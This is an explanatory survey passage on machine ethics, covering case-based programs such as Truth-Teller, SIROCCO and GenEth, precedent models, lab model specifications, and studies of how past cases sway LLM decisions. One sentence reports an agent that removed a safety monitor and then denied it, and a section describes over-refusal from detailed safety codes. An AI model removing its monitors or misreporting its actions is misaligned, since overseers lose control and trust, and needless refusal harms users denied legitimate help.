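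The program receives each of these stories as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons for each action, rather than as text. Its background knowledge includes about 80 kinds of relationship and a hierarchy of reasons with four at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. It then works through four phases.

1. **Alignment.** The program matches the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about the inexperience, and the other teams are entitled to a game played by the rules. Both reasons fall under fairness, so the program pairs them. Terry also has a reason to set children an example of honesty. Victor has no counterpart to it, so the program marks it as a difference.
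2. **Qualification.** The program labels each reason by how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involves. A reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it is ahead on at least one of the other labels and behind on none. Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's because a lawyer owes a client more than a coach owes the opposing teams.
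3. **Marshalling.** The program assigns the pair to one of five types, according to how similar the reasons and the stakes are, and selects the points that matter for that type.
4. **Interpretation.** The program turns the selected points into English.

The resulting text includes points on both sides. Victor has a stronger basis than Terry for telling the truth because his client trusts him. But Terry has the children to think of, probably gains little from silence, and has only unselfish reasons for honesty, while Victor may hope that candour will bring in future business. The text is very different when Truth-Teller compares Victor's case with that of Josh, whom a murderer asks for the address of an ex-wife. The output then states that a life is at stake in Josh's case, that Victor's reasons are far less critical, and that the two dilemmas are difficult to compare.

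Truth-Teller provides the kind of comparison that Strong's last step requires, but not a decision about whether Victor or Terry should speak up.

To evaluate the program, McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 20 of its comparisons of randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two comparisons written by people. The ethicists knew that the set included both kinds but not which were which. On a scale of 1 to 10, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, although two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human one on all three measures. In a second test, the ethicists graded five comparisons that all involved Victor, and the program's averages rose to 6.7, 6.9 and 7.0.

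McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program's comparisons were mostly reasonable but not as good as human ones. They cautioned that two human texts were too few and that the program and the people had not compared the same pairs. The graders were not fully independent either, since the paper's acknowledgements list Strong among the participants. Several graders complained that the program's comparisons never included "what if" questions, and they questioned some of its more abstract matches.

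### SIROCCO retrieves cases and principles

Truth-Teller receives both cases from its user. An assistant with thousands of old decisions would first have to find the relevant ones. A later program, SIROCCO, takes a new dilemma in engineering ethics and suggests which past cases and principles are likely to bear on it.

McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, begins with the gap between abstract principles and concrete facts. An intensional definition of a principle would state the exact conditions under which it applies, which McLaren considers difficult or impossible to do. An extensional definition instead consists of the instances to which experts have applied the principle. When experts explain a decision, they connect principles to particular facts, and over many decisions these connections show what each principle covers. The idea came from a study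 of hundreds of professional ethics opinions, which McLaren and Ashley describe in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*.

Suppose an ethics board once applied the public-safety principle to an engineer who kept quiet about a cracked beam. A new case about corroded cables may share no important words with that opinion, but in both cases an engineer knows of a structural danger and tells nobody. A program that stores the connection between this pattern and the principle can suggest both the principle and the old case.

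McLaren tested the value of these connections by removing them. The full version of SIROCCO predicted relevant principles and cases better than a version without them, and better than a program that searched the full text of the opinions. Like Truth-Teller, SIROCCO does not reach a verdict, so an engineer who receives two conflicting precedents still has to choose between them. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe SIROCCO as predicting relevance "without making judgments".

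Language models can now do much of the work of converting case texts into structured form. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) presents a tool for professional ethics committees that builds on McLaren's approach. A language model extracts nine kinds of component from each case, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints, and a user reviews the results at every step. In a case about an engineer's use of AI, the tool extracted 134 items, identified a tension between efficiency and competence, and listed five alternatives the engineer had not pursued, such as hiring a specialist.

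*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tested retrieval on 119 engineering cases. The tool's recovery rate for precedents the ethics board had cited was three to eight times that of random selection. This is a relative measure, so if random selection found 2% of the cited precedents, even an eightfold improvement would miss most of them. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports a second study, in which evaluators with engineering training found each of the tool's five views of a case helpful. Helpfulness is a reasonable standard for a tool that assists a committee, but an assistant that has to act on its own needs to know what the precedents require of it.

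### When a precedent binds a new case

The general idea of Horty and Bench-Capon's *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (2012) is that a court must decide consistently with how earlier decisions balanced the reasons on each side.

In this model, known as the reason model, a case consists of factors, each of which favours one side. A decision names a winner and a reason, which is one or more of the winner's factors that the court found sufficient. It thereby ranks that reason above all the loser's factors in the case taken together. A precedent binds a new case if two conditions hold:

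- The new case contains every factor in the precedent's reason.
- Every factor that favours the other side in the new case was also present in the precedent.

Let R be the precedent's reason, X⁻ the losing side's factors in the precedent, and Y⁺ and Y⁻ the new case's factors for the sides that won and lost the precedent, respectively. The precedent binds if R ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻. If the new case has an opposing factor that the precedent lacked, the court may follow the precedent or distinguish it, which means deciding the other way without contradicting the earlier decision. *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint* gives simple tests of this kind, which let a program use the relevant differences between two cases to check whether a decision is forced.

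In the example of the deleted dental appointment, suppose the employee had marked the entry private and the manager had asked about the absence. The employee left the appointment out, and the recorded reason is that it concerned health. The decision therefore ranks health above the manager's question.

| New entry | Factors for leaving it out | Factors for mentioning it | Does the dental precedent bind? |
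|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology clinic | Health | Manager asked | Yes, leave it out |
| Oncology clinic, and a document is late | Health | Manager asked, work delayed | No, the module may distinguish |
| School meeting marked private | Marked private | Manager asked | No, the precedent's reason is absent |

In the second row, the late document is a new factor, and the dental precedent doesn't rank it. If the module names the clinic because the work was late, it creates a second precedent, consistent with the first, that ranks delayed work above health. Even if the decision was poor, the module must then disclose any later medical visit that delays work, unless a further factor favors the employee.

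The first row depends on the recorded reason. If the employee had deleted the dental appointment because it was marked private, the precedent would not bind the oncology visit, which carries no such mark. Unlike most courts, a user who deletes a line from a draft gives no reason. A cautious module could assume that every factor in favor of leaving the entry out was necessary to the decision. The precedent would then bind fewer cases, but the module would not have to guess the user's reason.

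Precedents can also supply the ranking that Horty's default logic needs when two rules conflict, so nobody has to order every pair of rules in advance.

The result still depends on how specific the factors are. If the record lists "dental" and "oncology" as separate factors, the dental precedent does not bind the oncology case. If both count towards an intermediate factor, "health", it can. According to Bench-Capon's *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty show that adding intermediate factors binds some cases that the basic factors leave open and frees others that the basic factors bind. Bench-Capon thinks intermediate factors are invaluable for explaining a decision but should not constrain its outcome. On that view, the dental precedent could settle the oncology case only if "health" were itself a basic factor.

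### GenEth turns cases into a principle

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson derive a general principle from cases, and a machine can then apply that principle to new situations. Their early program MedEthEx gave advice on medical dilemmas, such as whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment. Ethicists can use its successor, GenEth, to derive principles in any field where they can agree on enough cases.

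The underlying theory comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose prima facie duties work much like default rules. It has several such duties but no general principle for deciding which one prevails. According to Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons' solution drew on John Rawls's proposal to generalise from intuitions about particular cases and then test the generalisation on further cases.

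Anderson and Anderson illustrate GenEth with a car that can take control from its driver. In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicists judge that the car should not take control. In Case 2, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control. Each action has a score for each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

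| | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the driver in control (preferred) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2: take control (preferred) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Difference** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

GenEth works only with the differences, (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, −2). These are positive examples, in which the first action is better than the second. Swapping the two actions gives the negative examples (0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2).

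The program learns by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that derives logical rules from positive and negative examples. The finished principle must cover every positive example and no negative one. GenEth starts with a principle that covers everything, because it only requires each difference to be at least −2, the lowest value possible here. It then raises these minimums until the principle excludes the negative examples.

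After Case 1, it needs to raise only one of them. The principle becomes "Δautonomy ≥ −1", where Δ is the difference between the two actions. The positive example passes with an autonomy difference of 2, and the negative example fails with −2.

Case 2 breaks this principle. Taking control is the better action, but its autonomy difference is −2, so it fails the test. The opposite choice passes. GenEth raises the minimum for staying in lane as well, which excludes the new negative example but still leaves out the positive one. It therefore adds a second clause, and the principle becomes:

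(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

The first clause covers Case 1, where the differences are 0 and 2. The second covers Case 2, where the lane difference is 2. Neither negative example satisfies either clause. In effect, an improvement in lane-keeping can now justify overriding the driver.

After four more cases, including a driver who speeds to take a passenger to hospital and one who fails to brake for a person in the road, the principle has five clauses. Roughly, the car should keep to its lane, avoid collisions and harm to people, and prevent speeding unless it may save a life. Anderson and Anderson chose this form of principle partly because they had earlier proved that adding up duties with fixed weights cannot capture how the duties interact. They can also trace each clause back to the cases that produced it, so the machine's explanation can include precedents as well as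 a rule.

Because the principle is explicit, anyone can check it by hand and find a case it does not settle. Suppose the driver is about to hit a bale of hay and nobody is in danger. Taking control scores 1 on preventing the collision and −1 on autonomy, while doing nothing scores −1 and 1. Subtracting the scores for doing nothing from those for taking control gives differences of 2 and −2, with 0 for the other duties. One clause of the six-case principle requires only Δcollision ≥ 1, so taking control is preferable. But another clause sets minimums for lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm, but not for collisions. Doing nothing satisfies that clause, so it is also preferable, and the result is a tie.

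None of the six cases involves a collision that threatens only property, so they gave GenEth no basis for distinguishing the two actions. Anderson and Anderson say that the principle does not cover everything a driving system might do and that more cases would refine it. One suitable case would fix this fault, but it is hard for a designer to know which case is missing.

### From reminders to an eldercare robot

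The Andersons call their general approach case-supported principle-based behaviour. A machine scores all its available actions, sorts them with a learned principle, and carries out one of the best.

They have applied it to a robot that reminds patients to take medication. If a patient refuses, the robot can accept the refusal or notify a supervisor. In an example from Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, notifying scores 1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and 1. The difference is (2, −2). According to the learned principle, notifying is preferable if any of these conditions holds:

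- Δharm prevention ≥ 1
- Δbenefit ≥ 3
- Δharm prevention ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1

The example meets the first condition, so the robot notifies the supervisor. If missing the dose would cause no harm but the patient would lose some benefit, the decision depends on the second condition. With an autonomy difference of −2, the benefit difference must be at least 3 to override the refusal.

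A prototype ran on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain that a supervisor first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and the greatest benefit at stake, and how many hours each takes to develop or disappear. The robot then updates the scores as time passes, so their accuracy depends on the supervisor's estimates. It may accept a refusal at noon and alert someone about it that evening, although the principle has not changed.

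The same paper describes a hypothetical, more capable robot, EthEl, in an assisted-living home. Once EthEl has charged its batteries, doing good outweighs maintaining itself, so it visits residents. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, it interrupts its round to find one. Another resident, busy talking, puts off a dose of medication, and EthEl accepts the delay. When the resident later ignores a second reminder, EthEl tells a nurse, because a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in pain without the medicine. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, later implemented the approach in a simulated robot and a real one.

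A robot that ranks its options can avoid failures to act that a guard would miss, because it stops charging its battery whenever helping someone ranks higher. This works only for actions on its list, each of which needs up-to-date scores.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to evaluate GenEth's principles. It measures how often an ethicist's answer to a dilemma matches the program's. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions on medication reminders, reconsidering a patient's treatment decision, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

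The headline figure is inflated because one of the five respondents was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, which puts their agreement at 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. Random answers would match about half the time, because each GenEth dilemma offers two actions.

About 60% of the questions also came from the training cases, whose verdicts GenEth's principles reproduce by construction. On these questions, the test measures whether outside ethicists accept the verdicts that the project gave the program. This is useful because the method depends on consensus, but it provides little evidence of how well the program generalises. Only the remaining 40% test the principles on new cases, and that is a small sample of about 11 questions across four fields.

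Disagreement was greatest over whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson respond that such a sensitive decision is less likely to be given to a machine. Agreement was clearer in the other three fields, which they regard as better suited to autonomous systems.

### Chatbots that learn from labelled answers

Inductive logic programming can also learn what an assistant should not say. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) applies it to a customer-service chatbot. Company codes include duties of honesty and fidelity but don't specify what these require in a particular sales conversation. A trainer therefore enters sample questions and answers and labels each answer as ethical or unethical, and the program infers the missing rules.

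In one worked example, the first answer promotes a product, without supporting evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer labels it unethical. From this single example, the program forms the rule that every answer is unethical. The second answer has supporting evidence and the trainer accepts it, so the program narrows the rule to cover only answers without such evidence.

The third answer warns customers that they will become fat without the product. It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer rejects it. The trainer accepts the fourth answer, which exploits emotions but doesn't spread a false belief. The program infers that the false belief made the third answer wrong, and adds a rule against answers that spread false beliefs. It has no rule against exploiting emotions alone, because the trainer accepted an answer that did so.

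*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) puts the method into a separate layer that monitors a chat. Software extracts each answer, translates it into logical facts and applies the learned rules. If no rule gives a result, a human expert labels the case and the program learns a new rule from it. In one example, a chatbot asked about a product's features replies that it is environmentally friendly. A learned rule classifies an answer as unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is irrelevant to the request. With no information about relevance, the system treats the slogan as irrelevant by default and labels the answer unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the system removes the label.

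The prototype sends alerts, but Dyoub and colleagues say a similar component could check answers in advance and block them. They tested the prototype on only a very small set of examples and name the shortage of training data as one of their main challenges. The translator handled only simple sentences.

Inductive logic programming handles small data sets better than most machine learning does, and it produces rules that people can read. But the program can build those rules only from the terms it has. In the 2019 example, the designers gave it three terms: lack of evidence, false belief and exploitation of emotions. It had no term for revealing a customer's earlier purchases, so it could not learn a rule against doing that, however many conversations it processed.

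### Who chooses the features

Critics can object that the people who choose the features have already made most of the moral judgments. Before GenEth processes Case 2, people have noticed that the driver's autonomy matters, scored it as mattering as much as lane-keeping, and named the right action. GenEth then only has to find a formula that fits. Anderson and Anderson expect that ethicists would agree with GenEth more often if the test questions emphasized the ethical features more. They may be right, but the ethicists would then have less to work out for themselves.

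The Andersons reply that GenEth has no built-in list of features or duties. To minimise bias, they specify only a general format: features, the degree to which each is present, and duties to increase or reduce them. The particular features and duties come from discussing cases with an ethicist. Their project website, *Machine Ethics*, also describes starting with agreement on cases and deriving the features from them.

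GenEth also reports a contradiction when the ethicist gives two cases identical scores but opposite verdicts. Suppose the ethicist scores the dental and oncology appointments identically but would let the assistant mention only the dental one. The ethicist must then withdraw one of the verdicts, add a feature such as the risk of discrimination, or use a wider range of scores for sensitivity. Anderson and Anderson treat time and probability as influences on a feature's score, which other parts of the system can calculate, rather than as separate features.

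This answers the charge that programmers covertly build in a moral theory. The contradiction check also helps a careful ethicist, but it does not fully answer the objection, because GenEth can expose a missing feature only when two cases in its collection conflict. If every appointment in the collection is the employee's own, no contradiction will reveal that a child's appointment also involves the child's privacy. The format also treats each feature as always something to increase or always something to reduce, and particularists deny that features have such a fixed direction. To handle the case of a company nurse who needs medical information, a person has to think of another feature.

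Anderson and Anderson hold that a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They add that GenEth can at least show whether ethicists disagree about the features, their degree or their relative weight. By this standard, if ethicists are divided over the clinic appointment, the assistant should ask the employee before it sends the update.

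## Language models that reason from written rules and past cases

GenEth and the chatbot monitor of Dyoub and colleagues both need people to name the morally relevant features before learning starts. A language model can work from an ordinary description instead, so nobody has to score the oncology appointment for sensitivity. The designer gives the model a written policy, perhaps some past decisions, and the draft email to the manager, and asks whether the assistant may send it. Because the model has learned from a lot of text about illness and offices, it may also connect "round three went fine" with chemotherapy, a link that few rule writers would think to include.

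In exchange, the verdict becomes probabilistic, because a language model usually picks each next word at random from the likely ones. The same question can therefore get different answers. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the same refund request six times, from a guest who had complained that the hot water in a rented flat ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The model approved the refund three times and refused it three times. A designer can make the answer repeatable by removing the random choice, but this doesn't make the answer any better founded.

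Engineers also cannot check a language model the way they can check an explicit module. Anyone can test the clauses of GenEth's principle by hand, and Dennis and colleagues could run ETHAN against every combination of violated concerns. A language model accepts any text as input, so tests can only sample its behaviour.

### Training a model on a document

Constitutional AI replaces many individual human ratings with a list of principles. The model selects the candidate answers that best fit those principles (Caputo 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*). Anthropic took some of the original principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

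Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its o-series models, trains a model to reason explicitly about the text of its rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure. A model receives a request together with the safety rules for that type of request, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards the poor examples. Training then uses the remaining examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model learns to reason as if the prompt still contained them.

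A module trained this way does not look anything up when it decides, so a change to a training document has no effect until the model is next trained. Edits to the norm base of Neufeld and colleagues, by contrast, take effect immediately. A designer who wants quicker changes can put the policy in the prompt, but the model must then read it for every decision.

### The laboratories' written specifications

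OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, is a public description of how the company's models should behave. OpenAI rewrote it on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new edition therefore starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. Firm limits apply only where people need protection.

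OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* rank the authority of each rule or instruction at one of five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Only the Model Spec can contain root-level rules, and nobody can override them in a conversation. A user can override a user-level default by asking explicitly. Guidelines on matters such as tone give way even to an implicit sign that the user wants something else. In Horty's terms, these are default rules ordered mainly by the authority of their source. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October edition left this order essentially unchanged.

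Suppose an employer gives the assistant a developer-level instruction to explain every absence in status updates, and the employee asks it to keep medical matters private. The developer outranks the user, so the update would mention the clinic visit. But Mowshowitz also notes that the new edition puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information as a concern of root-level rules. If naming the clinic counts as such an exposure, the root-level rule prevails and the update omits the visit. The result depends on this "counts as" judgement, which the language model makes itself, whereas Neufeld and colleagues write out judgements of this kind as constitutive norms.

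Other changes in the October edition are relevant to problems that guards have. The model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step to another agent. It may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision. In the calendar example, this would favour asking the employee about the clinic over silently writing "away until two". OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now waive it.

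OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes two further kinds of guidance that the Spec has long included for grey areas. Decision rubrics list considerations to balance. The rubric on side effects, for instance, favours reversible steps and proportionate actions, balanced against finishing the task quickly. Worked examples pair a request with a good answer and usually a bad one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, while the bad one first makes the user justify the business ethically.

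OpenAI says it uses few examples and usually chooses hard requests near a decision boundary. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples fail this standard because their answers are overdetermined, meaning several considerations support the same answer. A model cannot learn from such an example which consideration should take priority when they conflict. An example about a stranger who demands an employee's medical file would give a model little guidance on how to respond when a manager asks why a document is late.

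OpenAI argues that even a highly intelligent model needs more than an instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence does not determine how to trade one value against another, and such a general goal gives the public nothing specific to dispute. This is a good reason to publish rules even for a model that could have guessed most of them.

Anthropic's document for its Claude models relies more on explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says the document describes the values and behaviour the company hopes for, gives the reasons behind them, and directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. Mowshowitz contrasts the document's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October edition widened the difference. Reasons can extend to cases that no rule mentions, but readers can more easily agree on whether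 an answer broke a rule than on whether it showed good character.

Anthropic says that Claude's outputs may not always adhere to its constitution, and OpenAI lists several reasons why its models may not follow its own text: training may lag behind the latest edition, it can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The last problem is the hardest to detect, because the error appears only in situations unlike those in training. Constantin reports that, a week before the October edition came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

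### Detailed rules against short rules with cases

Both companies had to decide how much to spell out and how much to convey by example. Jin and colleagues tested this choice directly in January 2026. They suspected that detailed rules make a model too literal. In their example, an instructor asks students to attack a simple website that the class hosts. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse, although the exercise is legitimate.

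The researchers compared detailed safety codes, which covered twelve categories of hazard, with a very short code and illustrative cases. The short code was little more than an instruction to reflect on social norms and the law. In the first experiment, they put this material in the prompts of three open models: two sizes of Llama 3, and Deepthought-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 100, with higher scores for answers that would be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

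| Model | No safety text | Detailed codes | Short code with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The short code with cases had the lowest score for every model, but the gaps are small because the models already refused nearly all of these requests. The effect on safe requests matters more for an everyday assistant. Detailed codes caused over-refusal, making all three models markedly less helpful with requests they should have accepted. Jin and colleagues suggest that the codes drew the models' attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. A workplace assistant that reacted to the word "clinic" in the same way would be useless to a clinic's staff.

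In the second experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Deepthought-8B on 500 examples and tested them without any safety text in the prompt. Deepthought's harmfulness score was 2.12 after training on reasoning from detailed codes and 0.32 after training on reasoning from the short code with cases. Llama's scores were 0.87 and 0.32. Models that had learned to refuse outright scored zero but also refused many harmless requests. Training with cases also made the models somewhat less helpful, but not as much as training with codes did. Cases worked better than codes against requests disguised to get past the model's refusals, though neither gave reliable protection.

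Jin and colleagues then developed case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA). In training, the model receives a request that it ought to refuse, sometimes with a hint about the hazard, and produces several answers, each with a chain of reasoning. Training rewards correct decisions and good reasoning, and penalises drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour. They report that CADA reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal, and preserved performance on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

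These results favour cases, but they do not isolate what the cases contributed. The code with cases was also shorter than the detailed codes, and no group received the short code alone, so some of the benefit may have come from removing pages of rules that small models handled badly. The models were small and already old when the paper appeared, and a stronger model may be able to follow a long code without fixing on single words. The tests also used requests that were clearly harmful or clearly safe, so they do not show whether precedents help with close calls that the written rules don't settle, which is where a designer would most want them to help.

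### What past decisions do to close calls

Researchers had already proposed using precedents for such cases. In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues suggested case repositories, collections of judged cases from which AI systems could reason, and cited the legal tradition of reasoning by analogy in support. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang developed case law grounding, in which a person or a model uses retrieved past decisions to decide a new case. According to Yao and colleagues, precedents brought decisions closer to the accepted answers than high-level rules did in most of the communities Chen and Zhang studied.

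That work assumed the recorded decisions were correct. In November 2026, Yao and colleagues asked what happens if such decisions are wrong, and whether a model responds to the facts of a past case or only to its outcome. Refunds and warranty claims are less sensitive than medical privacy, but deciding them also requires applying general wording to particular facts.

The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax agency's rules on penalty relief, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four attempts. Only 24 of these stayed between 25% and 75% approval over 34 further attempts, so many were less evenly balanced than they had seemed, but the main effect was similar for the 24 and the other 41. Three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy and found that it did not directly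 decide 35.

For each request, the researchers wrote near-copies that changed a few facts. Some were strong claims that the policy clearly covers. In the hot-water example, guests in one strong claim had no hot water at all during a winter stay, and guests in another had no running water. Other near-copies were weak claims, such as one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. The model then decided the original request with either three strong or three weak claims shown beside it as past cases. The researchers marked all three "approve", marked all three "deny", or showed them without a decision.

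DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the requests when it saw no past cases. With them, its approval rates were as follows.

| Past cases shown | No decision shown | Marked "approve" | Marked "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong claims | 34.6% | 40.0% | 6.4% |
| Three weak claims | 58.5% | 76.7% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve", while keeping the written policy, the request and the facts of those cases the same, raised approval by an average of 39.1 points. The increase was 33.6 points with strong claims and 44.6 points with weak ones. Approval rose under all nine policies.

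Instructions reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. When Yao and colleagues told DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, the effect fell from 39.0 to 21.8 points. A blunter instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it only to 29.1 points. In a separate experiment with invented policies, letting the model reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

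The researchers repeated the test on three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of past cases, which differed from the request only on the criterion that made the request a close call. The table gives the percentage-point change in approval for the original set, then the second.

| Model | Decisions changed from "deny" to "approve" | Strong claims shown instead of weak ones, without decisions |
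|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4, −3.6 | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8, +2.3 | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

Yao and colleagues detected no positive effect of the recorded decisions on Opus and Sol, the largest models in their families, or on the mid-sized Terra. With the second set of cases, Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions. But an average near zero can hide opposite reactions. With the same cases, "approve" marks on balance raised Opus's approval for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

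The facts of the past cases affected all six models in an unexpected direction. When the past cases were shown without their decisions, approval was 13 to 41 points lower when those cases were strong claims than when they were weak ones. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a small complaint next to a family with no running water. A designer who removes the recorded decisions because some may be wrong still leaves facts in the prompt that change the verdict.

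In a working system, a search program would choose the past cases from a store. The researchers built a store of 780 cases and had a keyword search pick three for each request. When they reversed every recorded decision in the store, DeepSeek's approval rate moved 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. It still moved 15.6 points after they removed cases nearly identical to the request. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

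The two strongest models, Sol and Opus, agreed with the human judges less often when they were given retrieved cases with the correct decisions. Sol's agreement was 94.9% without any past cases and fell by 15.4 points with them, while Opus's fell by 19.7 points. This comparison covers only 39 requests, and the human answers are a consensus on hard questions. Even so, adding an accurate archive to a strong model may not improve its decisions.

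The size of these effects depends on the set-up. The researchers wrote the past cases to resemble the requests closely, and chose requests on which DeepSeek wavered. When DeepSeek saw cases written for a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions dropped to 6.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The tests included no privacy decisions and no records from a real business. Since models in the same family differed so much, an operator would need to repeat the audit on its own data, and again whenever it changes models.

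### Showing a case and reasoning from it

In the reason model of Horty and Bench-Capon, a precedent binds a new case only if its reason applies there and the new case adds no important consideration for the opposite outcome. By that standard, only some of the decisions recorded in the audit should have mattered.

If a refund desk has refused a strong claim, consistency is a reason to refuse a weaker one. But refusing a weak claim is no reason to refuse a stronger one. For example, the desk can refuse guests who left the tap running and still pay a guest whose tank was too small. DeepSeek barely distinguished between the two cases. Its approval rate fell by 28.2 points, from 34.6% to 6.4%, when earlier strong claims were marked "deny", and by 26.4 points, from 58.5% to 32.1%, when earlier weak claims were marked "deny", although those weak-claim refusals were no reason to refuse the new request.

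Its response to approvals was closer to what consistency requires. Approving a weak claim supports approving a stronger one, and the "approve" marks added 18.2 points when the past claims were weak, compared with 5.4 when they were strong. The comparison is rough because many of the past cases differed from the request on a criterion other than the one in doubt. Still, the pattern for refusals looks more like copying a nearby answer than working out what a precedent requires.

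A case without a decision sets no precedent, but such cases still influenced the judgments of every Claude and GPT model tested. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may notice features that the strong claims have and the request lacks, and treat them as important whether or not they matter under the policy. Or the strong claims may raise the standard the model applies to the request, as a brilliant candidate makes the next one look ordinary. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

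The model's stated reasons do not reveal the problem. DeepSeek described the hot water as an advertised amenity that did not work when it approved the refund, but called the trouble a minor inconvenience when it refused the same request presented alongside strong claims. Both phrases come from the policy, and a reviewer who read either explanation alone would probably accept it.

The same thing could happen with the calendar. Suppose the assistant retrieves three old entries about psychiatric treatment, all of which the employee kept from the manager, but the store has lost those decisions. A dental appointment might look harmless enough to mention by comparison. If the store still has the decisions, a model that follows the retrieved decisions might also withhold a school meeting, although the employee withheld the old entries because they concerned health.

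One remedy is to have a language model list the factors in the new case and in each precedent, then have a small program check whether the precedent binds. The program would give the same result every time for the same factors, and a person could inspect the lists. The language model could still miss or invent a factor, but an error in a list is easier to find than the influence of a neighbouring case on a paragraph of prose.

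### The argument from jurisprudence

Caputo argues that judges and language models face the same problem, long debated by legal theorists, of how to combine general rules with past decisions. A judge begins with the rules, looks for a pattern in the precedents and extends it to the new case. If several patterns fit equally well, the judge chooses between them by appealing to justice, policy or principle. A language model likewise extends patterns from its training text, and alignment is the attempt to influence which extension it produces.

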